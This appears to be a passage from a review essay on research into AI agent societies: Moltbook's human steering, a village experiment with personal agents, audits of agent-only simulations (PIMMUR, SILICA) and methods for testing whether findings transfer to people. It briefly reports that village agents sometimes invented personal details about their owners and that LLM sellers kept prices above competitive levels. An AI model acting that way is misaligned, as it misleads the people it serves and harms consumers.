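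Li's main validation used the shutdown. Moltbook reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents. Among agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that agents with active human operators came back first.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 36.9% conflicts with the 54.8% that Li reports for the full data, and using the higher figure would shrink the difference. Li also gives conflicting accounts of the restart. In one, autonomous agents had to wait for their owners to notice the outage. In the other, they needed no reconfiguring and resumed before the human operators did. If the calculation included the shutdown gap, agents that posted both before and after it would tend to score as irregular for that reason alone. Even without these problems, the result would mainly identify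 attentive owners, who may or may not have written their agents' posts.

The 54.8% is therefore not a usable estimate of how many agents people were steering. Li also wrote the paper in under three weeks, with extensive help from AI tools, and warns that it may contain errors. The timing of comments is more convincing evidence of coordination. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in the first part of Li's data, nearly all on one day. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments typically came 12 seconds apart.

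### Tracing six viral phenomena

Li also traced six themes that had made headlines. For each, Li searched for keywords to find the earliest post, checked the timing of its author's posts, and compared how common the theme was before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | Timing of first author | Fall in frequency after shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
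| "Crustafarianism", a lobster-themed religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | Ambiguous | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| Talk of "my human" | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| A secret AI language | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Mixed evidence |

None of the themes began with a clearly autonomous agent, but this is weak evidence that humans started them. Only four of the first authors had a timing class, and a random four of the authors Li classified would include no clearly autonomous agent about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). The search terms also included common words such as "existence" and "prophet", so the earliest match may be unrelated to the posts that later went viral.

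The drops in frequency do not show that owners in particular were the cause either. Mentions of "my human" fell almost fourfold, and Li attributes this to a disruption of the platform's own suggestions. The conclusion about hostility to humans is based entirely on a drop of this kind.

Evidence about particular posts is more persuasive. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who traced several widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist. Researchers can also interview the agents' owners. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), a study of how humans sustain the agents' novelty, reports interviews with owners about how they set up their agents and whether they changed how they guided them. Interviews cannot cover a whole platform, but even a modest sample could show how often inferences from timing are wrong.

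Without such evidence, it is safest to narrow the claim. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) did not verify that its Moltbook accounts were non-human, so it limits its findings to agent-like text.

### Familiar statistics, little conversation

De Marzo and colleagues asked how closely Moltbook resembles a human network, whoever is behind the accounts. In eight months of data, they found many of the statistical patterns of human sites. A few posts attracted many comments, while most attracted hardly any. Attention also faded at a rate similar to that on human sites, with a ten-hour-old post gaining comments roughly a tenth as fast as a one-hour-old one. The clearest difference was in voting. A discussion with ten times as many comments had only about six times as many upvotes, whereas on Reddit it would have about ten times as many.

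Individual exchanges on Moltbook look much less human. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 85.6% of threads, no comment ever received a reply, and that 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts. The first figure partly reflects how small most threads were, since a thread with one comment cannot contain a reply to a comment. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 13% of discussions with at least 25 comments were completely flat. But the typical discussion of that size was still only three levels deep, and larger discussions were wider but not much deeper.

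Reciprocity, the share of links in which both agents have replied to each other, was also low, although estimates vary. Li put it at 1.1%, *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) at 2.9%, and Zerhoudi and colleagues at 3.3%. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) reported 19.7% for the first three and a half days, counting replies to comments as well as to posts. The papers' human comparison figures range from about 20% to 70%, but some measure who follows whom rather than who replies to whom.

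Researchers disagree about whether agents adapt to one another. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether an agent's later posts became more like its own best-rated posts or the posts it had commented on. Neither happened more than in randomised comparisons. They also found that which agents were most influential kept changing.

Feng and colleagues report that agents, especially popular ones, posted more after their most upvoted post. This result and the other study's can both be right, because an agent can post more without changing what it writes about. But Feng and colleagues also found that agents' content drifted away from their stated interests after that post, which is harder to reconcile with the other study. They measured activity as the share of an agent's posts that came after its most upvoted one. This measure has a weakness, because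 the share would be high for any agent whose most upvoted post happened to come early.

### How both descriptions can be true

Holtz points out that many networks that are not social also have heavy concentration and short chains of contacts. A ranked feed is enough to produce the concentration. If agents comment on the top posts, and comments keep those posts at the top, a few posts will collect most of the comments even if no agent replies to another.

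A case outside Moltbook supports this explanation. In June 2026, thousands of AI agents began using a small public wiki to help one another pass a timed test. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) reproduced how unevenly the agents gathered on pages, using a simple model in which agents copy what they see. So a statistical match with Reddit is weak evidence of what would happen if people joined a network of agents. People who post a question usually want an answer, which they might not get on Moltbook.

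Moltbook's instructions also shaped behaviour. At each heartbeat, agents download a checklist from the site and work through it. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 archived copies of the instruction files and compared activity before and after several changes:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on new agents (8 February): actions per agent on its first day | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main community (14 February): such posts per day | 24,055 | 4,167 |
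| Instruction not to post just because time has passed (about 1 March): posts per day | 33,868 | 17,616 |
| Replying to activity on one's own posts made top priority (about 1 March): threads in which the author took part | 13.1% | 12.7% |

The researchers had no comparison group, and the site was changing quickly, so other events may account for some of these shifts. Still, the first three were large and fast enough to suggest that agents were following instructions. Before March, the checklist had never told agents to look for replies to their own posts, which could explain why authors so rarely returned. Adding that step made no visible difference, but the researchers had only four days of data after the change.

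Instructions can also produce what looks like a convention. Every posting example in the instructions used a community called "general", which held 63% of all posts. The lack of conversation on Moltbook is therefore a finding about agents working through a particular checklist, and agents given a different checklist might converse more.

### A village where people approved the introductions

Researchers studying Moltbook had to guess when people were involved, but an experiment in California in June 2026 recorded people's decisions. It took place at Edge Esmeralda, a month-long temporary village for people interested in technology, science and art, where each participant could claim a personal AI agent. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, a report by one of the organisers, counts 239 agents over four weeks.

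The agents recommended events, registered their owners for them, and looked for people their owners might like to meet. Owners told their agents what they wanted, which ranged from a cofounder to a buyer for a spare bottle of milk. A matching service searched for people with compatible wishes, and their agents then negotiated. An agent could ask questions, demand evidence or turn the match down. About twenty residents wrote their own rules for how their agents should negotiate. If both agents saw a reason to continue, the introduction could go to their owners.

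| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Possible matches | 9,688 | – |
| Introductions recommended to people | 572 | 5.9% |
| Introductions accepted by both people | 147 | 25.7% |

Agents were much quicker to agree than their owners. For connections that people eventually accepted, the median negotiation between agents took 4.9 seconds, while the median time from finding a match to both people saying yes was 20 hours.

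An agent-only version of this experiment would have ended with the 572 recommendations. People took up about a quarter of them, so agreement between two agents was a poor predictor of whether their owners would talk. Because both people had to accept, this low rate doesn't show that people disliked most of the suggestions. If both were equally likely to accept and decided independently, each said yes about half the time, since 0.51 × 0.51 ≈ 0.26.

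The acceptance figures do not show why the other 425 introductions failed. People may have rejected them, missed them or been too busy. Cosmos Institute reports that schedules overflowed and that arranging meetings became a burden in itself. We also cannot tell how well the agents filtered matches, because nobody asked people about the 9,116 that never reached them. Nobody compared the agents' introductions with random ones or with an ordinary directory, either.

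An accepted introduction meant only that two people had started chatting. The organisers have not yet measured whether these introductions led to useful relationships, and list this as a question for a future experiment. Agents sometimes invented personal details about their owners, so some people may have accepted introductions based on false information. The village also attracted an unusual number of people who build technology, and they may be more willing than most to follow an agent's suggestion.

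Each agent was known to have an owner, but it could still be unclear who was posting. Residents built a forum where agents wrote 469 posts. Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that two replies in one discussion seemed to come from different agents but were posted from the same account.

People also had less say in how the village awarded grants from a community fund. Residents used their agents to create 82 AI personas, which judged funding proposals according to values their owners had given them. An algorithm turned those judgments into grants totalling $10,000. One owner said their persona had voted much as they would have, but the owners did not confirm the final allocation before it was recorded. The grants therefore reflect the personas' judgments, without the check that cut the recommended introductions from 572 to 147.

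## Audits of agent-only experiments

Moltbook's instruction files shaped much of what its agents did. Researchers also write instructions for the agents in a sandbox, so a sandbox result may come from those instructions instead of the agents' interactions. If it does, there is little point in asking whether the result still holds when people join the network. Two audits from 2026 looked for this problem. One checked the designs of hundreds of published simulations and reran five of them. The other had twelve models play five games that people had already played.

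### Six requirements for a simulated society

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) sets out six requirements for simulations that use AI agents to learn about human groups. The requirements were drawn up after a reading of 39 papers, then applied to 576 studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026.

| Requirement | Example of a breach | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile: agents have different backgrounds | Agents differ only in their names | 85.4% |
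| Interaction: agents respond to what others actually do | A prompt tells a lone agent that ten others chose A | 92.6% |
| Memory: agents keep and update what they learn | Agents paraphrase a rumour and then forget it | 83.5% |
| Minimal control: prompts don't ask for the result | A prompt tells agents to show confirmation bias | 46.7% |
| Unawareness: agents can't tell what the study is testing | Agents play a famous game in its textbook form | 37.7% |
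| Realism: claims about people rest on human data | Researchers compare the agents only with a mathematical model | 36.1% |

Of the studies, 91.1% broke at least one requirement, and only 14 clearly met all six. The percentages in the table leave out studies that reported too little to judge. The team treats these percentages as upper limits because unpublished prompts may well contain problems.

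A breach is a weakness in a study's design and does not prove the finding wrong, so the 91.1% is not an error rate. But the low score for realism fits with a systematic review by Larooij and Törnberg, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, which found that researchers often settle for results that look plausible, or for measures only loosely tied to the mechanism they are meant to explain.

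To check for steering, the team gave six recent models each study's instructions and its goal. On average, the models judged that 50.6% of the prompts pushed agents towards the result. This figure is uncertain, partly because the models differed widely. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72% of the prompts and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 27%. The models also agreed only moderately with human judges on a sample of 33 simulations (average Cohen's kappa 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They tended to flag personality descriptions that people considered harmless.

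### Models that recognise the experiment

The same six models also read the instructions without the goal and guessed what the researchers were studying, correctly in 65.2% of cases. They recognised social dilemmas most often, at 84%, and open-ended agent societies only 25% of the time. Barrie and Törnberg's worry that agents in the naming game may be acting out published results could therefore apply much more widely.

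When the team ran this test on its first 39 papers with older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 4, the recognition rate was 50.8%. The team concludes that more capable models are less suitable for replicating these experiments. This is plausible because newer models were probably trained on more of the literature and can infer more from a short prompt. But the two rates come from different sets of studies, and the later set may contain better-known experiments. Giving old and new models the same prompts would show whether the newer models recognize more experiments.

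The test may also overstate what agents notice during a simulation, because it told the models to look for a social experiment that the prompt might be replicating. An agent choosing a move has no particular reason to do that.

### Five experiments run again

The team then reran five studies, each first with its original design and then with one that met the requirements. It chose studies with public code, a design that broke the rule on control or awareness, and a claim that the agents resembled people.

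| Experiment | What the team changed | Original design | Revised design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | 56% of agents believed the news at the end | 33% believed it |
| Social balance | Let agents infer relationships from conversation | 61% of groups ended up balanced | 34% were balanced |
| Telephone game | Removed an instruction to be as accurate as possible | Messages lost their meaning slowly | They lost it faster |
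| Herd effect | Replaced a list of others' answers with conversation | Odds of switching answers about 1.5 times as high | Agents switched less often |
| Network growth | Replaced counts of connections with impressions from conversation | A few agents gained many connections | The same pattern |

The fake-news experiment is the simplest case because the only change was deleting the instruction about confirmation bias. Agents given that instruction repeated it in their reasoning and endorsed the story, while agents without it often asked for independent verification. Rewording the prompts narrowed the gap between the two conditions from 23 to 16 percentage points.

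The social balance experiment tested an old theory that groups of three avoid certain patterns, such as one person being friends with two people who are enemies of each other. The original prompts told each agent who liked whom, then asked whether its opinion of another agent would now be positive or negative. Some agents cited the theory by name as they decided. In the revised version, agents had personalities, talked in a group, and described their opinions in their own words. An agent who befriended two agents who were enemies typically remarked on the awkwardness and kept both friends. Conversation alone barely changed the number of balanced groups, but the number fell when the team also gave the agents distinct personalities and stopped spelling out the relationships.

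The herd-effect result is harder to interpret. Hearing peers argue for an answer differs from reading that eight of them chose it, and the weaker effect may mean only that the conversations were less persuasive. People also see bare counts on sites that display votes or ratings. The original design may therefore have measured a real response, but to a narrower situation than claimed.

The network growth finding survived a redesign of the experiment. Agents joined one at a time and chose up to three friends. The original design showed them how many connections everyone had, which was a strong cue to pick the popular ones. In the revised design, each newcomer talked to every existing member, and a few agents still became far better connected than the rest. The revised design also didn't need to shuffle the agents' names, which the original had done to stop the model favouring certain ones.

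In the paper's results, most effects weakened and one stayed the same, although its summary says that collective phenomena "often vanish or reverse" under its rules. The five studies were not a random sample, and most of the reruns used old models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, so nobody can infer from them how many of the other 571 findings would survive.

### Which requirements matter for agents as themselves

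The team says its requirements apply only to simulations of human society, not to studies of how groups of AI agents behave. For example, a population of identical agents may accurately model a company that deploys a thousand copies of one assistant, even though it is a poor model of a town. A study of AI traders needs human data only if it compares them with people.

Some of the questions behind the requirements still matter. If a prompt asks for a behaviour, the study shows that agents follow instructions, which is a much smaller finding than if they had behaved that way unprompted. The LLM sellers that kept prices 22% above the competitive level had been told to maximise long-run profit. A real shop might well give its agent the same instruction, so the result is useful, but it applies to agents with that instruction. Awareness can matter too, as it did in the dispute over the naming game.

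### Where agents match people and where they stop

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, the source of the naming-game benchmark discussed earlier, introduces a test called SILICA. Its only author, Raad Bin Tareaf, built the test from five sets of games, each with a human anchor, meaning a published human result stated as a number or distribution. Bin Tareaf tested twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, in 9,115 runs.

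To decide whether a model matched people, Bin Tareaf mostly used an equivalence test. An ordinary significance test asks whether two averages differ, and a study with too little data may find no difference even when there is a large one. An equivalence test requires evidence that the averages are close. The model passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for

model average − human average

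lies between −ε and +ε, where ε is a margin fixed in advance. For contributions to a public good, ε was 10% of what each player started with.

In the first round, for instance, people contribute about 50% of their points. Groups of Qwen2.5-14B agents averaged 57%, with so little variation over 30 runs that the interval for the difference ran from roughly 6 to 8 points. The difference would be statistically significant, but the model passes the equivalence test because the difference is reliably smaller than 10 points. The distinction also matters in the telephone-game rerun, where the PIMMUR team found no significant difference between agents with no instruction about accuracy and agents told to be as inaccurate as possible (p = 0.079). That result does not establish that the two groups behaved alike.

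| Game | Human result | Models that matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods, first round | Contribute 50% | 8 of 11 |
| Public goods, tenth round | Contribute 15% | 0 of 11 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate 20% to 50% of the time | 0 of 12 |
| Ultimatum game | Offer the other player 40% | 1 of 12 |
| Dictator game (the other player cannot refuse) | Give 28% | 0 of 12 |
| Naming game | Always form a convention | 10 of 12 usually did |

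The prisoner's dilemma row shows the number of models whose average fell within the human range, and the naming-game row shows the number that formed a convention in most runs. In the fifth set, two players each request 11 to 20 points, and a player gets a bonus for requesting exactly one less than the other. Qwen3-32B came close to the human spread of choices, but most of the other models did not.

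In the public goods game, which shows the main pattern, people start by contributing about half of their endowment and then cut back as they see others contributing less. Most of the language models also started near half, but by the tenth round seven of the eleven were contributing more than at the start, three had not changed, and only one was contributing less. A simple program that matches its contributions to other players' reproduced the human decline much better than the language models did, falling from 48% to 7%.

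Adding punishment made the mismatch between agents and people worse. When people can pay to reduce a free-rider's earnings, contributions usually rise. Among agents, the option lowered final contributions in four of the nine models where the comparison was possible. Contributions tended to fall furthest in the models that spent most on punishment. Someone who tested a punishment rule on these agents before introducing it to people could therefore have rejected a rule that works for people.

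Even in the first round, two of the eight models that passed matched only the human average. They contributed almost exactly half in every run, so they did not reproduce the differences between people.

### The same rules in a different layout

Bin Tareaf also changed the presentation of each game one feature at a time. Changes that gave agents new content, such as a selfish personality or an instruction to reason step by step, significantly altered behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons. Changes that presented the same information differently, such as putting a personality description in a table, did so in only 8 of 71, but some of the effects were large. Listing the two actions in the opposite order cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation from 85% to about 27% and Llama 3.1's by 40 percentage points. Phi-3 formed conventions in 90% of runs when its personality description was a sentence and in none when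 it was a table.

Larger commercial models can be as sensitive to prompt format as small ones. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same personality written in different formats. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with a plain version and 23.0% with a descriptive one. The largest gap between formats was about 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A researcher who used only DeepSeek would have thought the format hardly mattered, and an earlier paper on the same experiment, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), warns that checking a few models can miss the problem.

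Interaction between agents can magnify the effect of a format. Switching from the plain format to the descriptive one changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four simple programs, and by 75 points against a copy of itself. This may be because an agent that defects gives its partner a reason to defect too. Claude and Gemini showed the same pattern, but DeepSeek became slightly less sensitive when it played a copy. Testing agents one at a time therefore gives only a rough idea of how sensitive a society of them will be to format.

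Ye and colleagues distinguish changes to a simulation that mean something in the situation being modelled from those that do not. If an online echo chamber appears only when like-minded users are already connected, the finding applies to networks where they are. If cooperation depends on whether a personality is written in plain or descriptive form, the finding applies only to that implementation. The work does not compare the agents with people, so a result that holds under every change of format could still be wrong about people.

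### Remembered results and real incentives

Because models' training data includes descriptions of these games, Bin Tareaf also changed the payoffs so that the well-known result no longer earned the most points. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Normally both get nothing if the responder rejects, so a responder who cares only about points should accept any offer. People often refuse offers below about a third of the total. In the changed version, a responder who rejects gets 40 points, so one who cares only about points should refuse any offer below 40.

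At first, agents also made the offers, and most models never offered between 30 and 40 points, the only range where the human habit and the new incentive lead to different responses. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every responder the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, twenty times each.

Only R1-Distill, the one model trained to reason, clearly followed the incentive. It rejected offers of 37 points or less over 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-32B is the best example of a model reproducing a remembered result. Under the new rule, it rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, close to the point where people start accepting offers in the ordinary game. People are also well known to defect at the end of the prisoner's dilemma, and Qwen3-32B did so in 32% of final rounds in a version where cooperating always gave the higher payoff.

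Most of the other failures seem to come from models not responding to the incentives at all, rather than from memory. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both rules, even an offer of 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. Two models refused nearly everything in the ordinary game, where accepting always earns more. Two others moved their cut-off in the wrong direction when the rule changed. An average rejection rate would not reveal this lack of response.

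Bin Tareaf also asked the models whether they recognised each game, and their answers did not predict how they behaved. This weakens the case for treating PIMMUR's 65.2% as a measure of contaminated results. When a model recognises a game, that is a reason to test it with changed payoffs, and the result of that test is better evidence of contamination than recognition alone.

### A control that overturned an explanation

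In SILICA's naming game, six models reached a convention after 50 meetings, the earliest point where the scoring rule could detect one. Bin Tareaf still had the full record for five of them, and in all five the agents matched on the first name in the list in each of the first twenty meetings. With ten names, random choice would produce a match one time in ten. Bin Tareaf concluded that the agents were recalling a convention rather than negotiating one.

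The transcripts suggested that the experiment's setup explained the agents' quick agreement. Every agent had seen the names in the same order, and the software recorded any unreadable reply as the first name. Bin Tareaf reran the game with a separate random order for each agent and a random name in place of unreadable replies. The five models then needed 75 to 129 meetings to agree. They still settled on a favourite name, so they shared a preference, but they also had to do some negotiating that the fixed order had hidden. A seventh model, Qwen2.5-7B, took at least 14 times as long as before and failed to agree in one of three runs.

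Flint Ashery and colleagues shuffled the names from the start in their naming game, so this flaw does not affect their result. But SILICA's long list of variations did not include the one that mattered, and Bin Tareaf added it only after reading what the agents had done. Passing a standard set of checks is therefore weak support for an explanation if none of the checks tests the most likely alternative.

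### Three grades of evidence

SILICA grades each finding on a ladder with three levels:

1. *Exploratory*: the finding holds in the standard set-up with at least one model.
2. *Robust*: it also keeps its direction in at least 80% of the variations, in at least three families of models, and does not reverse when the payoffs change.
3. *Transferable*: it also passes the equivalence test against the human result, and the transcripts are consistent with the mechanism found in the human experiment.

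No finding reached the third level. Only convention formation reached the second, with exactly three model families (Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2). Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 come from the same developer, so counting developers instead of families would have left every finding at the exploratory level.

Bin Tareaf publicly deposited the equivalence margins and main outcomes about three hours before the first recorded run, but the ladder was not part of that plan. Another researcher could reasonably have drawn its levels differently. The results in the individual games do not depend on the ladder and are the stronger evidence. Bin Tareaf did the study alone, and found and corrected two wrongly copied values in one of the human anchors. The data and code are public, so others can check for further mistakes.

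A bigger limitation is the choice of models. All twelve were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and the only reasoning model completed just part of the tests. *SimBench*, a benchmark that compares models with human responses from 20 datasets, found that even the best models had limited ability to simulate people, but that larger ones did better. SILICA's results on size are mixed. Qwen3-32B was the closest of its family to people in the number-request game and in the last round of the public goods game, where it was also the only model whose contributions declined. But it started that game at 15%, much further from the human 50% than several smaller models. The failures in later rounds may therefore not apply to the best current models. The commercial models were also sensitive to format, however, which suggests that size alone will not solve the format problem.

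The human anchors come mostly from university participants in Europe, North America and Israel, and three of the seven rest on a single experiment. They also describe people playing with other people, so "transferable" on this ladder means that agents among themselves behave like people among themselves. It doesn't show that a finding holds when the two mix. The GPT agents in the traffic game would have failed a comparison with all-human groups, yet their habits carried over when people joined. Agents that passed could still fare worse once people saw them labelled as AI.

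## How to test whether a sandbox finding holds with people

Similar results in all-agent and all-human groups do not show how mixed groups will behave, so transfer has to be tested separately. Researchers state the claim and the target network, list how that network differs from the sandbox, and run the inexpensive checks before recruiting people.

### Stating the claim and the target network

The claim "Warned agents cause traffic jams" is too vague to test. A testable version would be "In a city where a quarter of commuters let an agent choose their route and the rest choose their own, warning everyone about crowding lengthens the average trip." This version specifies the network's members, their roles, the share of agents and the outcome.

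The claim that trips get longer is a claim about direction. A claim about size would add an amount, such as five minutes or more, and a claim about mechanism would add a cause, such as agents avoiding the recommended road. Researchers need to decide in advance which of these they are testing, because the results can differ for each, as they did in the traffic game.

If agents stand in for people, the claim must also suit how much the agents vary. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* suggests asking whether the research question would still have an answer if every agent behaved like the average member of the population. Granovetter's 1978 work on threshold models, which the paper cites, shows why. Suppose 100 people will each join a protest once enough others have joined. One needs nobody else, one needs one other person, one needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts,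 the next follows, and eventually everyone joins. If all 100 had the average threshold of 49.5, nobody would start.

The paper reviews 21 simulation studies, 14 of which compared their agents with human data or earlier findings about people. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the variation, and seven of those nine found less variation among agents than among people. Nine of the 21 studies addressed questions that depend heavily on variation, such as how opinions polarize, but only four of these checked both the average and the variation.

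If agents match people on average but vary too little, they can still support a claim about a general pattern, according to the paper, but not one about exact proportions or individual decisions. In a game where players try to guess two thirds of the average guess, GPT-4 often chose 33, 50 and 66, as people do, but it chose other numbers much less often than people do. If the agents' average is also wrong, the simulation may not be informative about people.

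### Listing what differs

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, propose a method for comparing a study with its target population. The researcher draws a diagram of what causes what, then marks every variable that might work differently in the target. Leaving a variable unmarked assumes that the same process is at work in both populations, and a critic can challenge that assumption. If the researcher has to mark every variable, the study by itself supports no conclusion about the target.

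For the traffic claim, the list might begin like this:

| Difference from the sandbox | Why it could matter | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|
| The city's agents run on several models | Claude and Gemini agents did not get stuck on one road | Rerun the game with those models |
| Owners write their own instructions | Some may tell their agents to ignore warnings | Rerun it with varied instructions |
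| Drivers have more than two routes | Agents that avoid one road may spread over the others | Add roads to the game |
| People drive most of the cars | They may take whichever road is empty | Test with people |

Not every difference belongs on the list. For example, real roads have names and the sandbox roads may not, but this should matter only if the agents respond to the names. Rerunning the sandbox with named roads can test that in minutes.

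### Starting with the cheapest check

The first three checks in the table need no human participants, and neither do most of the tests behind the PIMMUR requirements and the SILICA ladder, so it makes sense to run these first. Suppose a rerun costs $50 and has a one in four chance of overturning the finding, while an experiment with people costs $5,000. Doing the rerun first saves $1,200 on average, after paying for the rerun. A cheap check that is almost certain to pass is less useful, so researchers should start with the checks that have the highest chance of exposing a problem per dollar.

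The next easiest option is to show agents recordings of real people. Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025) did this in *To Mask or to Mirror*, using a survival exercise called Lost at Sea. They put 748 people into 187 groups of four, each with two men and two people who did not identify as men. Group members discussed the task, said how willing they were to lead, and elected a leader whose score determined the group's reward. In 88 groups, members saw each other's chosen names, avatars and pronouns. In the other 99, everyone appeared as an animal such as "Bear".

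The researchers then gave each LLM agent one person's profile and the transcript of that person's group discussion. The agents rated their willingness to lead and voted, but held no discussion of their own. The researchers had tried letting models write the discussions, but those conversations went in directions that never appeared in the human data. With real transcripts, a difference between the agents' votes and the people's votes could not come from a difference in what the group had said.

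People elected a man in 65% of groups when identities were visible and 55% when they were hidden. With identities visible, the elected leader scored on average 14.5% below the group's best member. Gemini agents chose the same leader as the matching human group 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and their leaders fell short of the best member by a similar amount. Claude agents rarely chose the same leader as the human groups but chose better ones, about 2% below the best. When the researchers removed the agents' personal profiles, agreement with the human groups fell to chance. These were small models from early 2025, so the differences between companies' models may no longer hold.

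The same design could test agents in their own right if researchers left out the human profiles. It would show whether a habit from the sandbox persists when agents encounter what people actually say and do. It cannot show how people respond because, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge, people influenced the agents but the agents could not influence them. In the traffic game, researchers might have learned from recordings of human drivers that agents still avoided the recommended road, but not that people used that road more as the number of agents rose.

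### Reweighting an earlier result

If someone has already run a similar experiment with people, it may be possible to adjust the result to a new network. Pearl and Bareinboim call this problem transportability. In their main example, researchers test a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can take the result for each age group in Los Angeles and weight it by New York's ages:

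P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z)

Here y is the outcome, z is the age group, and the sum runs over all age groups. The expression do(x) means that the researchers imposed treatment x instead of letting people choose it. P refers to Los Angeles and P\* to New York.

The same arithmetic can adjust for the share of agents. Suppose researchers publish each member's contributions in groups where 25% of members are agents, and people then contribute 6 tokens more and agents 1 token more. The average increase is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 1 = 4.75 tokens. For a network with 75% agents, the predicted average increase is 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 1 = 2.25 tokens.

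That prediction assumes that people respond the same way however many agents surround them. But they might contribute more only because other people are watching. If their increase falls to 2 tokens in a network made up mostly of agents, the true average increase is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.25, a little over half the prediction. Reweighting erred in the other direction in the traffic game, where people adapted and kept the roads more balanced than it predicted.

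The examples in Pearl and Bareinboim's paper do not involve people who influence one another, but one is similar. In it, the treatment changes the variable that researchers weight by, such as a biological marker that lies between a drug and a disease. The simple formula is then wrong, because the weights must describe the target population under the treatment. A researcher who weights people by how much they trust their group would have the same problem if the arrival of agents reduced trust, because weights measured beforehand would no longer describe the group.

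Whether researchers should adjust a result for a new population also depends on why that population differs from the original one. Suppose New Yorkers and Angelenos differ in language skills, which don't affect how they respond to the treatment. If the skills differ because the two populations differ in age, and age does affect the response, researchers need to adjust the result. If New Yorkers just learn the language younger, they should leave it unchanged. Data on skills, treatment and outcomes can look identical in both cases, so researchers need to know how the difference arose.

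Reweighting is most useful for stable characteristics such as age, in networks where the proportion of agents is one that researchers have already tested. It cannot turn an agent-only result into a forecast for a mixed network, because the sandbox contains no human responses to weight.

### Correcting a simulation with human data

A small amount of human data can correct a large simulation. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes several methods of this kind, which it calls statistical calibration. One is prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, researchers simulate many cases, including the cases of everyone in a smaller human sample, and calculate

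estimate = average simulated outcome + average of (human outcome − simulated outcome)

Researchers can correct a simulation's average prediction by subtracting its average error for the people in the human sample. If the simulation predicts an average contribution of 60 tokens but is on average 8 tokens too high for the people tested, the corrected estimate is 52. The simulation doesn't have to be accurate for this to work, but the people and the simulated cases must represent the same population, and the model must not have trained on the responses used to correct it.

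A more accurate simulation makes the estimate more precise. Suppose researchers test 200 people whose outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and simulate 10,000 cases with a standard deviation of 0.8. If the differences between human and simulated outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error is

√(0.8² / 10,000 + 0.6² / 200) ≈ 0.043

The 200 people alone would give a standard error of 0.071, and matching 0.043 without the simulation would take about 540 people. But if the differences have a standard deviation of 1.1, the standard error rises to 0.078, which is only as precise as a study of about 164 people. The researchers would then have done better to ignore the simulation.

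They can avoid this loss by giving the simulation less weight. A tuning weight λ multiplies the simulation's contribution, where 0 ignores it and 1 gives the formula above:

estimate = human average + λ × (average over all simulated cases − average simulated outcome for the people tested)

The best weight depends on how closely the simulated and human outcomes are correlated.

| Standard deviation of the differences | Correlation | Equivalent number of people, λ = 1 | Equivalent number, best λ |
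|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 537 | 537 |
| 1.1 | 0.27 | 164 | 215 |

Real gains have been closer to the second row. *This human study did not involve human subjects* reports that Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones and gained the equivalent of at most 1,275 more human decisions, or about 13%. Krsteski and colleagues gained up to 14% on two social surveys. In the example above, a correlation of only about 0.34 would produce a 13% gain. Adding simulated responses may still be worthwhile where human participants are expensive, but it rarely replaces many of them.

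Skipping the correction because a model seems accurate is risky. The same paper cites a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90% accurate. When the researchers used those labels in a regression as if people had produced them, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Small errors have this effect when they are more common in one group than another.

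For a claim about a mixed network, the human data must come from people in that network, because calibration moves the simulation's result towards the behaviour of the people sampled. In the traffic game, people took the recommended road 51% of the time in all-human rooms and 91% of the time in rooms with 15 agents. If researchers simulated the 15-agent rooms and corrected the result with data from all-human rooms, they would get an answer near 51% rather than 91%, and a larger simulation would only make that wrong answer look more precise.

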